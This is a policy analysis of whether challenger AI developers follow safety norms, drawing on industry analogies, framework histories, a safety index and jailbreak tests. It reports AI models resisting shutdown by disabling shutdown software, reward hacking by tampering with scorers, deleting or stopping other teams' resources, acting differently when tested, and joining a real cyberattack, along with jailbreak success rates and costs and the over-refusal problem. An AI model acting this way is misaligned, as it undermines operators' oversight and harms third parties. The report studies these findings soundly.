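
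So it is hard to show that new airlines deliberately economised on safety. Inexperience better explains the problems they did have. Pilot error caused 0.60 accidents per million departures at the newer airlines, compared with 0.16 at the large established ones. Rose's research also found that airlines had fewer fatal accidents as they gained experience. A later audit for the US Congress, GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996), found that airlines in their first five years of operation had higher rates of accidents, incidents and enforcement actions between 1990 and 1994. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, suggested that these airlines were adding planes faster than they could train staff and maintain their fleets.

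The studies may disagree partly because the regulator watched new airlines more closely in some periods than in others. The study that found new airlines safer suggested that they had faced stricter official scrutiny. In the early 1990s, when new airlines did worse, GAO found that the FAA's national guidelines did not single them out for extra inspections. The studies' periods and methods differ too much for this to be more than a plausible explanation.

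Financial trouble is more clearly linked to safety than newness is. Rose studied 35 airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that when an airline's operating margin rose by 5 percentage points, say from 5% to 10%, its fatal accident rate fell by more than 15% the following year. Incidents, which are less serious than accidents, fell by about 20% at the smallest airlines in the sample and by 10% to 12% at mid-sized ones after the same rise in margin. At the largest airlines, higher profits went with slightly more incidents. Rose suggests several reasons why big airlines' safety spending might vary less, including easier access to capital and closer attention from regulators.

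This part of the airline evidence best fits the argument that a start-up has more reason to cut safety than a rich challenger such as Meta. But a cheap product is not a reliable sign of poor safety. A later comparison in FlightGlobal's *Study highlights superior strategy and organisation* gives accident rates of 2.38 per million departures for the four largest US low-cost airlines and 4.98 for the five largest mainline ones. These low-cost airlines, however, had survived and grown, while most of the 19 in the earlier study had gone out of business by 1991.

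Small airlines also improved their safety when others required it. In the late 1970s, the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes. It required better training, more maintenance and, for the first time, a minimum list of equipment. Commuter airlines' passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. In the 1970s, commuter airlines in general were far more dangerous than jet airlines, but those in the network of Allegheny, a larger carrier, already matched the jet airlines' safety record. Rose doubts that easier routes and better planes fully explain this.

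### Joining a safety programme without improving

The chemical industry is a test of a different idea, that a voluntary standard can improve weak performers. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The US industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

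The practices required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. For example, a company had to work on reducing its waste, but it chose its own target. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled anyone for falling short, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

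King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that US law requires from factories, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. King and Lenox offer two reasons a poor performer might want to join. It could learn the most from other members, and it could use membership as a "smoke screen", because outsiders would find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones if they all followed the same code.

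The members did not catch up either. After 1990, they improved slightly more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That stricter method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

A second, more informative comparison is with the years before the programme. After 1990, the yearly reduction in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points at non-members but by less than 2 at members. This difference remained significant under the stricter method.

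The members had weak environmental records but were strong in the market. They were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than the companies that stayed out. In 1990 they made up about 9% of the companies but owned roughly a third of the plants. The smaller, more obscure companies outside the programme were closer to challengers than the members were, and they were the ones that sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, a standard could put pressure on outsiders while shielding the companies that sign it from scrutiny.

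Later research has had mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants and corrected statistically for the fact that companies chose whether to join Responsible Care. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list it alongside King and Lenox's study among those that found such programmes counter-productive. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), also by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, found that Responsible Care helped reduce accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A voluntary code may work best where following it is already in a company's interest.

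The nuclear power industry went further than the chemical industry. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it created an institute to inspect its plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute covered fewer companies, which competed less with one another, and a government regulator backed it. It twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

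### How far the comparison with AI holds

Responsible Care is the closer parallel to AI safety frameworks, which also consist largely of procedures that each company designs for itself. A developer's decision to publish a framework is therefore poor evidence that its models are safe. This applies to leaders as well, since the companies that joined Responsible Care and then improved so little were mostly large and well known.

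The airline evidence is harder to apply to AI. New airlines bought their planes from the same few manufacturers as everyone else and could not fly without official approval. An AI challenger has to train its own model, and the California and New York laws require a published framework, not a licence. Airlines also had their own strong reason to avoid crashes, which kill their customers and destroy their planes. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a weapon, the victims will mostly be strangers to the company that built it. That makes weak safeguards against misuse more like pollution, where Responsible Care did badly, than like a plane crash.

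The problem of inexperience probably carries over to AI. An AI company that grows quickly may release an unsafe model because it has too few people who know how to test it, even if its managers want to be careful. Such a company needs expertise more than a stronger incentive. But neither industry had a prize for finishing first anywhere near as large as the one in the race models. An airline that spent an extra month training its pilots did not risk losing the whole market, so the temptation to hurry may well be stronger in AI than these records suggest.

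The records behind these studies may be the hardest part to reproduce for AI. King and Lenox could compare companies only because the law made every large plant report its emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Counting disasters can't replace such reports, because disasters are too rare. With three fatal crashes among 19 airlines, economists could not agree on whether new airlines were more dangerous, and an AI catastrophe would be much rarer than a plane crash. A challenger could run a serious risk for years without a disaster, so direct tests of its safeguards are more informative than its history.

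## Have challengers adopted the norms on paper?

Of the six challengers in the July index, only Meta and xAI had published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute had found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral by 3 June 2026, when it stopped collecting evidence. (The institute's web summary states this explicitly only for the three Chinese companies, but its full report includes Mistral.) Yet all six had signed at least one public promise to manage severe risks.

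### xAI's four versions of a framework

xAI promised to publish a safety framework in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. Nine months later, and 17 months after Anthropic's first policy, xAI (2025) posted an eight-page draft. It covered only future models "not currently in development", so it applied to no version of Grok that anyone could use. The limits were placeholders. For a test of practical virology, for example, the draft gave the limit as "X%", with 15% as an example, and noted that expert virologists score 22.1%. xAI said it would publish an updated version within three months.

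That period ended in May 2025 without a new version. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in its model catalogue for businesses. A week later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that the model had come without a system card (another name for a model report). xAI claimed to have tested it internally. On 20 August the company published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and its first full framework, the *Risk Management Framework* (2025). The card was six weeks late and the framework three months late. During those six weeks, customers had to decide without the card whether to use Grok 4. Nobody outside the company could check whether the tests had come before the release.

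xAI then became more regular. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated September, the company states that it tested the model's safety before release. Two more cards followed, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) in April. Both reuse the refusal test from the Grok 4 card. It consists of single requests that break xAI's rules, and a second model judges whether Grok refused. The questions are internal, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and it doesn't cover attempts to wear the model down over a long conversation.

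The problem recurred in July 2026, when Grok 4.5 launched without a model card, according to two small outlets, handyai in *Model Drop* and Park (2026) in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. By Park's date, the launch came exactly a year after the release of Grok 4. SpaceXAI later published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, and it has also published one for the next model, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI states that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models, but it gives no deadline for doing so.

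By September, xAI was using safety in its marketing. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the company's claim that Grok 4.7 set records on two tests of refusing malicious requests, one in biology and one in hacking. xAI chose which results to announce, so they are weak evidence about the model. But the announcement is some evidence for the race to the top, because a company advertises refusals only if it thinks they will impress someone.

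xAI also published a new version of its framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), on 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). This version set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

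The second limit matches the example figure in the draft and would allow a model that lies under pressure 49% of the time. xAI dropped the draft's other proposed limits, which covered tests in areas such as virology and hacking, but it still listed several of those tests and said it planned to add more limits.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, drops the two numerical limits in the previous version and names no safety tests. In other ways it is stricter. xAI now makes evaluation a precondition for public release, adds large-scale manipulation to its list of risks and plans for state-backed thieves, whereas the December version promised protection only against non-state ones. Much of the wording comes from the European Union's code of practice. The document now looks more like the leading developers' frameworks, but outsiders have less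 chance of catching xAI if it breaks its commitments.

### Meta's framework and its first serious use

Meta has gone further, reaching version 1.1 of its framework by July 2025 and publishing a fuller replacement in April 2026. The new framework puts each model in one of three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, and critical. A model is high-risk if releasing it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack.

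Meta's own tests put its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, at the high level for chemical and biological risks. The company added safeguards, judged that they had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and then released the model, which is how a framework is supposed to work. The Grok 4.1 card, by contrast, does not give the model a risk level.

Meta's report is also much more detailed than xAI's card. For its summary of dangerous-capability tests, the Future of Life Institute cites 56 pages of Meta's report and three pages of xAI's card. Meta tested whether Muse Spark could automate AI research, which xAI's card doesn't mention. But Meta made all the important judgements itself, and the institute's reviewers recommended that Meta set up a way to audit its compliance.

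This contrast fits the argument that a challenger with a large existing business has more reason to be careful. But it covers only two companies, and Meta can also afford more staff to write reports.

### What the signatures led to

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 agreed to identify capabilities they would treat as red lines, plan what they would do if a model reached one, and publish a safety framework. Seven of the nine developers in the index signed. By June 2026, all three leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published frameworks. Of the four challengers that signed, Meta and xAI had published theirs, but Z.ai and Mistral had not.

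A company that publishes a framework also has to put it into practice. In the institute's survey, Anthropic said it had implemented most of its framework. The index lists Meta as having done the same, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. Nobody outside these companies has confirmed this.

In December 2024, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, announced a Chinese version of the commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed. According to the index, Z.ai and Alibaba signed too. The companies promised to test their models for severe threats by attacking them as a malicious user would, be open about what the models can and can't do, and create internal structures responsible for safety.

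Singer found parts of the Chinese commitments so similar to the Seoul text that he thought one had probably inspired the other. But the Chinese commitments put more emphasis on data security and infrastructure and include a line on open-source models, while the Seoul text is mainly about red lines. A Chinese company that never publishes a red line has therefore not clearly broken its commitments.

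The promise of openness is easier to check. The institute looked for published tests of five kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or misaligned behaviour, and manipulation. It found none for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a test of finding software flaws, but it presented the score as an achievement and not as part of a risk assessment. Mistral, which signed only the Seoul commitments, had published nothing on any of the five dangers for its Large 3 model.

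These companies may have run such tests privately. China requires developers to carry out security assessments before launching a public service, which gives them a reason to report to regulators instead of the public. But no binding national rule there explicitly covers frontier risks, so a company could pass its official assessment without testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

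Singer hoped in January 2025 that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the next summit, in Paris, but DeepSeek and Alibaba still hadn't signed as of June 2026. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. No chief executive of a leading AI company signed it, though Zhang's own company still hadn't published a safety framework.

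### How the index grades the nine developers

The index compares the developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public documents and sent every company a 35-question survey. The seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero). They judged companies against fixed standards, not against each other, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six area scores.

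| Developer | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

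Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. xAI still scored higher than Z.ai and Alibaba for its framework and its risk assessment, the two areas closest to safety norms, so its fall doesn't show that it had abandoned those norms on paper. Much of the fall came from its F for current harms, for which reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including children. A company's overall score can fall because its product gets worse, even if its safety documents improve.

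The institute also assessed xAI using older documents, the August 2025 framework and the Grok 4.1 card, although xAI had published a newer framework in December and a newer card in April. The December framework partly answered the reviewers' complaint that xAI's limits didn't bind its releases, because it described its two limits as criteria for deployment. But it still allowed xAI to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risk that a particular test had shown.

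### Objections to the grades

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. The reviewers might favour companies whose leaders talk about the end of humanity over those, such as Mistral, whose leaders play down the danger.

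This bias probably affects the challengers' scores more than their ranking. Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, is the area most open to it. All six challengers got an F there, so it does little to separate them. Whether a company has published a framework also doesn't depend on the institute's views.

A second problem is that the index rewards disclosure. The institute concedes that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices to itself. It has to assume that official reports are true, and it can't assess important things that companies rarely discuss, such as how much they spend on protecting their weights. This is a serious weakness for judging how safe a company is, but it matters much less for judging whether the company has adopted norms on paper, since the purpose of several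 of those norms is to get companies to publish information.

The four companies that didn't answer the survey, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, also have the four lowest scores. They may have had little to report, or they may have lost marks for safety work that the institute never heard about. The best clue is that Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba, which didn't, have scores just 0.01 apart, so answering doesn't seem to raise a score much by itself. xAI had answered in every earlier edition, so its silence this time is at least a step back in openness.

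Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is risky. The complaint has some basis, because one indicator is whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, and this is very hard to prevent once users have the weights.

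But a developer that publishes weights can also publish a framework and test results. Meta's framework covers open releases. Mistral's argument makes test results more important, because a business can't choose the right controls for a model without knowing what the model can do.

Finally, the index leaves out Moonshot. The institute chose its nine companies partly from a leaderboard of user votes in April 2026, and it made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

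### Which norms reached the challengers

The evidence behind the grades is more useful here than the grades, because it shows how far each norm had spread by 3 June 2026. The counts exclude frameworks published after that date.

| Norm | Leaders (of 3) | Challengers (of 6) | Which challengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul or Chinese commitments | 3 | 6 | All |
| Published a safety framework | 3 | 2 | Meta, xAI |
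| Published biological and cyber risk tests for the assessed model | 3 | 2 | Meta, xAI |
| Published tests of its ability to automate AI research | 3 | 1 | Meta |
| Judged the model against the framework's risk levels | 3 | 1 | Meta |
| Published a policy protecting whistleblowers | 2 | 0 | None |
| Published a detailed description of how the model should behave | 2 | 0 | None |
| Ran controlled trials of whether people could do more harm with the assessed model | 0 | 0 | None |

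All three leaders also completed a voluntary questionnaire on AI safety from the G7 group of rich democracies, and none of the challengers did. (The three Chinese companies are not based in G7 countries.)

Norms that demanded more work, or gave outsiders more to hold against a company, spread less. Signing a commitment takes almost no work, but judging a model against the framework's own limits can force a company to delay a release. Among the challengers, only Meta had published such a judgement. The last row of the table shows that the leaders don't always follow the most demanding norms either. Anthropic ran controlled trials for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7, the model in the index.

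Imitation probably explains part of this pattern. Meta and xAI are American companies that compete with the leaders for staff and customers, so they should be among the companies most likely to follow the leaders' example. xAI also published its first draft seven months before California's governor signed the law on frameworks, so that law can't have required it. But the draft followed a promise xAI had made in front of governments, and the company finished its December version just as the law came into force. Mistral made the same promise in Seoul, but two years later it had published no framework and there was little other evidence that it had kept the promise.

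## How much weaker are challengers' safeguards when tested?

The best challengers' models refuse openly harmful questions almost as often as the leaders' models do. But when testers try to get around the safeguards, those on some challengers' models fail almost completely, while those on recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly hold. Google DeepMind is an exception among the leaders, because its models have repeatedly done worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

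Most of the public evidence is very new. In August 2026 the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, pointed out that hundreds of public benchmarks measured what models could do, while developers measured safety privately and against their own standards. Three public comparisons then appeared in the first three days of December.

### What the tests measure

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model turns down. It shows how the model responds to someone who asks openly and accepts a refusal, which a determined attacker won't do.

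An attacker will probably try a jailbreak, meaning any technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful request. It is much more dangerous because building a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs many answers. Testers can count the universal jailbreaks they find or estimate how much effort it takes to find one.

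Other tests cover agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, for example by running commands on a computer. Testers look at what the agent does as well as what it writes. They may give it a harmful task, or give it a harmless one and see whether it cheats or resists being shut down.

### FAR.AI's test of four companies

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, offers the most direct comparison. In June and July, the team ran the same 1,500 attacks against each of the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

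The requests asked for help with chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, or cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these five areas. The researchers first tried each attack on a handful of requests and dropped the attacks that did badly.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
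|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

Of the expert's attacks, 77% were universal against Grok in at least one area, compared with 46% against Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok's weakest area, cyberattacks, at $24.

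The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT, so the $14,000, unlike the other two figures, is their estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find one this way, if one exists. A true success rate of about 3 in 1,000 could still produce no successes in 1,000 random attacks.

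Mistakes in the scoring are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against human judgements of 600 answers. The graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2% of the failures as successes, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, which is a bigger limitation. The $58 buys detailed cooperation from the model, but the instructions it gives may not work. However, Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that the strongest models lose little of their ability when jailbroken.

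The test also left out the most powerful attacks, which adapt to the model they target. Xander Davies's team has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the team's work on GPT-5, Davies reported a 100% success rate against frontier models, although breaking them had become much slower. Safeguards that held in July might therefore still fail against a skilled team with enough time.

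### Why Gemini's result matters

xAI was the only challenger FAR.AI tested. With one challenger and three leaders, the results can't show how challengers do in general, and one of the leaders was much closer to xAI than to the other two.

Google had a safety framework and far more money than Anthropic, so neither a missing policy nor a lack of money can explain the result. Timm and colleagues note that the strongest safeguards followed more than a year of work on several layers of protection. OpenAI deployed layered defences in July 2025, two months after Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards. Davies likewise attributes most of the improvement he has seen to effort and investment, and little of it to more capable models. A company's effort depends partly on its priorities, which its position in the race doesn't determine.

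Other tests support the finding about Google. In January 2026, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* applied the same procedure to seven models, including some from Alibaba and from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. GPT-5.2 stayed safe in 97% of adversarial tests that used images. On one of the report's benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL both scored about 60% for safety. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas and found that GPT and Claude had improved while Gemini had got worse.

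OpenAI's models don't always do well either. The security firm Mindgard found a jailbreak that made ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent images, and Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that it also worked on Grok. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, a live ranking of the most jailbroken model families over six months, placed OpenAI's GPT family third and Grok fourth, behind two of Meta's models. The ranking covers whole model families and uses known weaknesses, so it doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does show that the order depends on which models and attacks the testers choose.

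### Open-weight challengers refuse well until someone attacks

FAR.AI's July comparison covered only closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. Most of the challengers publish their weights, and their results depend heavily on the kind of test.

Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, tested several open-weight models on well-known safety benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron scored within 1.4 points of a Claude model. DeepSeek V4 Pro did clearly worse. Ubicloud warned that a buyer who looked only at these scores would conclude the leading open-weight models were about as safe as Claude.

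FAR.AI's test of a newer Kimi model shows why it would be a mistake to judge safeguards by direct requests alone. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, which would have ranked it among the safest models in the world on a refusal test. When they tried to bypass its safeguards, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

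Mindgard had similar success in July with two earlier versions, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, which gave its researchers instructions for making biological weapons. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reports that Moonshot began an internal review and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. The BBC published the article two months after the discovery and six weeks before FAR.AI's report on K3.1 Pro. If the review led to changes, they weren't enough to protect the newer model.

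For FAR.AI's July test, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the hundreds of harmful requests they needed. They chose open-weight models to rate many of the drafts because closed models often refused to.

### Later tests of the leaders and xAI

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker launched on 1 December by the AI safety company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a weapon. For biological weapons, the estimates were 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, they were 1.4% and 5.7%, respectively.

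An attacker can keep trying, so the chance of eventually succeeding is higher than these percentages. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and a company that runs its own model can suspend an account long before the twenty-fourth attempt, while an attacker who has downloaded a model can keep trying without that limit.

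Google is again behind OpenAI, but only by a factor of two to four, whereas FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT. Google may have strengthened its safeguards between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4. The tests also differ, since getting one success on one request is much easier than finding a method that works on three quarters of requests. Unless either test is repeated on both generations, it is hard to tell how much each explanation accounts for the smaller gap.

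Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. Of the 24 models in the contest that ended on 27 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and the open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%.

xAI has a better result in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a ranking by a security vendor. Its newer Grok 4.7 is third with 93.3 points, behind Claude Sonnet 5 with 98.0 and Claude Haiku 5.5 with 94.6. This is some outside support for xAI's own claims about Grok 4.7, but it comes from a different test, so it doesn't show whether Grok would now survive FAR.AI's attacks.

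### How the models behave as agents

Arena, which runs the user-vote ranking of chatbots, published its first agent safety ranking on 3 December. According to 凤凰网, it drew on 180,000 real conversations to select 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving hacking, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena gave each request to 15 open-weight models five times, in an environment cut off from the internet.

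On average, the models did what the request asked in 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, did so in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. The developers all publish their weights, yet the rates vary twelvefold, so open weights alone don't explain weak refusals. Training matters a great deal, at least for requests without a jailbreak.

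Average compliance rates also understate what a user can get by retrying. The models complied at least once in five runs for 28.8% of requests, and M3.1 Flash did for 68.3%. If runs were independent, a 15% compliance rate would have produced at least one success for 56% of requests, so the models are fairly consistent about which requests they accept. Agents can also do harm before they refuse. In 29.5% of cases, a model had already taken some action before refusing.

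Arena hadn't yet tested closed models, so its ranking can't measure the gap between challengers and the leaders. Gray Swan's test of "reward hacking" can, at least for some companies. Reward hacking means completing a task by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Gray Swan gave agents ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios. In one run, an agent told to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

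GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Again, OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of everyone else, including Google, the third leader. Open-weight models did worst as agents overall, according to Whitehead (2026) in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

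Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran the fullest public test of a Chinese challenger's agents. In October, it put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several of them, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools.

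The model still had serious faults. When warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In a different task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun's researchers thought the model's drive to finish a job could override its caution. A business could avoid most of the shutdown problem by adding one instruction, but only if it knows the instruction is needed.

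### What makes the comparisons hard

Testers usually test closed and open-weight models under different conditions. They reach a closed model through its developer's filters, while an open-weight model on their own computer has only its trained refusals.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced the firm's Safety Index on 1 December, discloses that the firm tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without filters, to imitate a motivated attacker. The comparison is fair for that purpose, since an attacker who can download a model has no reason to leave a filter on. But it can make a challenger look more careless than it is, because many customers use Kimi or DeepSeek through a service that may have its own filters, which the comparison leaves out.

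Testing a model with and without its filter would help isolate the filter's effect, provided that nothing else changed. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service with its filter on, and then on another company's service without that filter. The second test also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, so a difference between the results could come from the filter, the reasoning or the host.

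Another difficulty is over-refusal, since a model that refused every question would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, now repeatedly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology questions that range from harmless to potentially catastrophic. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless questions in October and 57% in early November. Most of the other scores hardly changed.

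Part of the leaders' advantage in security thus makes their models less useful. A biologist whose ordinary question Claude refuses may well move to a rival. An older test of over-refusal, AIMS's *XSTest*, no longer separates models well, because many now do very well on its 450 questions. The Safety Index is meant to measure both kinds of mistake by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type, though its score gives more weight to refusing the harmful ones. The index covers only harms that almost everybody condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction and child abuse, and leaves out manipulation and bias. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make models, helped develop the list of risks it uses.

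Tests of misuse show very little about loss of control, where a model goes beyond what its operators want. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks in the week of 13 July. At about the same time, during OpenAI's testing, it took part in a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted this model and a more capable unreleased one were responsible. Filters that block a terrorist's questions don't stop a model from breaking into another company's computers while working on a task its developer set.

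Tests of agents come closer to this danger, but a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Fangcun warned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise the tests, so its ordinary behaviour could be worse. The same could be true of a leading developer's model that rarely cheats in tests.

### Is the gap narrowing?

Repeating one test on successive models from each company would give the clearest answer. FAR.AI did this on a small scale. It found no universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, or in their successors. In biology, the expert's attacks found 10 in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random attacks found more in total in the newer model. xAI had improved its protection against perhaps the worst danger, but it hadn't moved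 closer to the leaders overall.

The evidence on xAI's safeguards has looked better since July, mainly because of Grok 4.7's position in the F5 Labs ranking. DeepSeek has also made progress, though Fangcun compared V4.1 Flash with DeepSeek's own earlier models, not with a leading company's. The best open-weight models have little room left to improve on openly harmful questions.

I see the least sign of the gap narrowing in resistance to attack, especially for open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was one of the strongest challengers' models of the autumn, and its safeguards failed almost every time they were tested in November. Davies saw much less progress for models whose weights an attacker can alter than for closed ones. xAI can install filters like the leaders' whenever it decides to pay for them, but an open-weight developer can't add them to copies people have already downloaded.

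## Are developers who publish model weights a special case?

Developers who publish model weights are a special case in one respect, because they lose every safeguard that depends on controlling access to the model. They can still do the safety work that comes before release, and they have no better excuse for skipping it than companies that keep their weights private.

### Why a challenger gives its weights away

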